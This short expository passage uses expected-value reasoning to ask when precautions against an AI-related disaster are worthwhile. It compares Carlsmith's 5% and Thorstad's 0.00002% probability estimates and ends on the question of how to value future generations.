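Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of a disaster, and the disaster would do a thousand times as much harm as the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile if the disaster has a probability above 0.2% without it. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% is 25 times that threshold, so raising it to 99% would not change the decision. A probability that high could justify more drastic precautions, such as giving up superintelligence altogether, so people who want a complete ban have more reason to argue about high probabilities than people who want better testing.

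At Thorstad's 0.00002%, the same precaution would be worthwhile only if the disaster were more than ten million times as bad as the cost of the precaution. Some people believe that human extinction would be that bad, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. On their view, even the smallest estimates in this debate could justify action. The argument then depends on how to value those generations and on whether anyone can estimate such small probabilities well enough to act on them.
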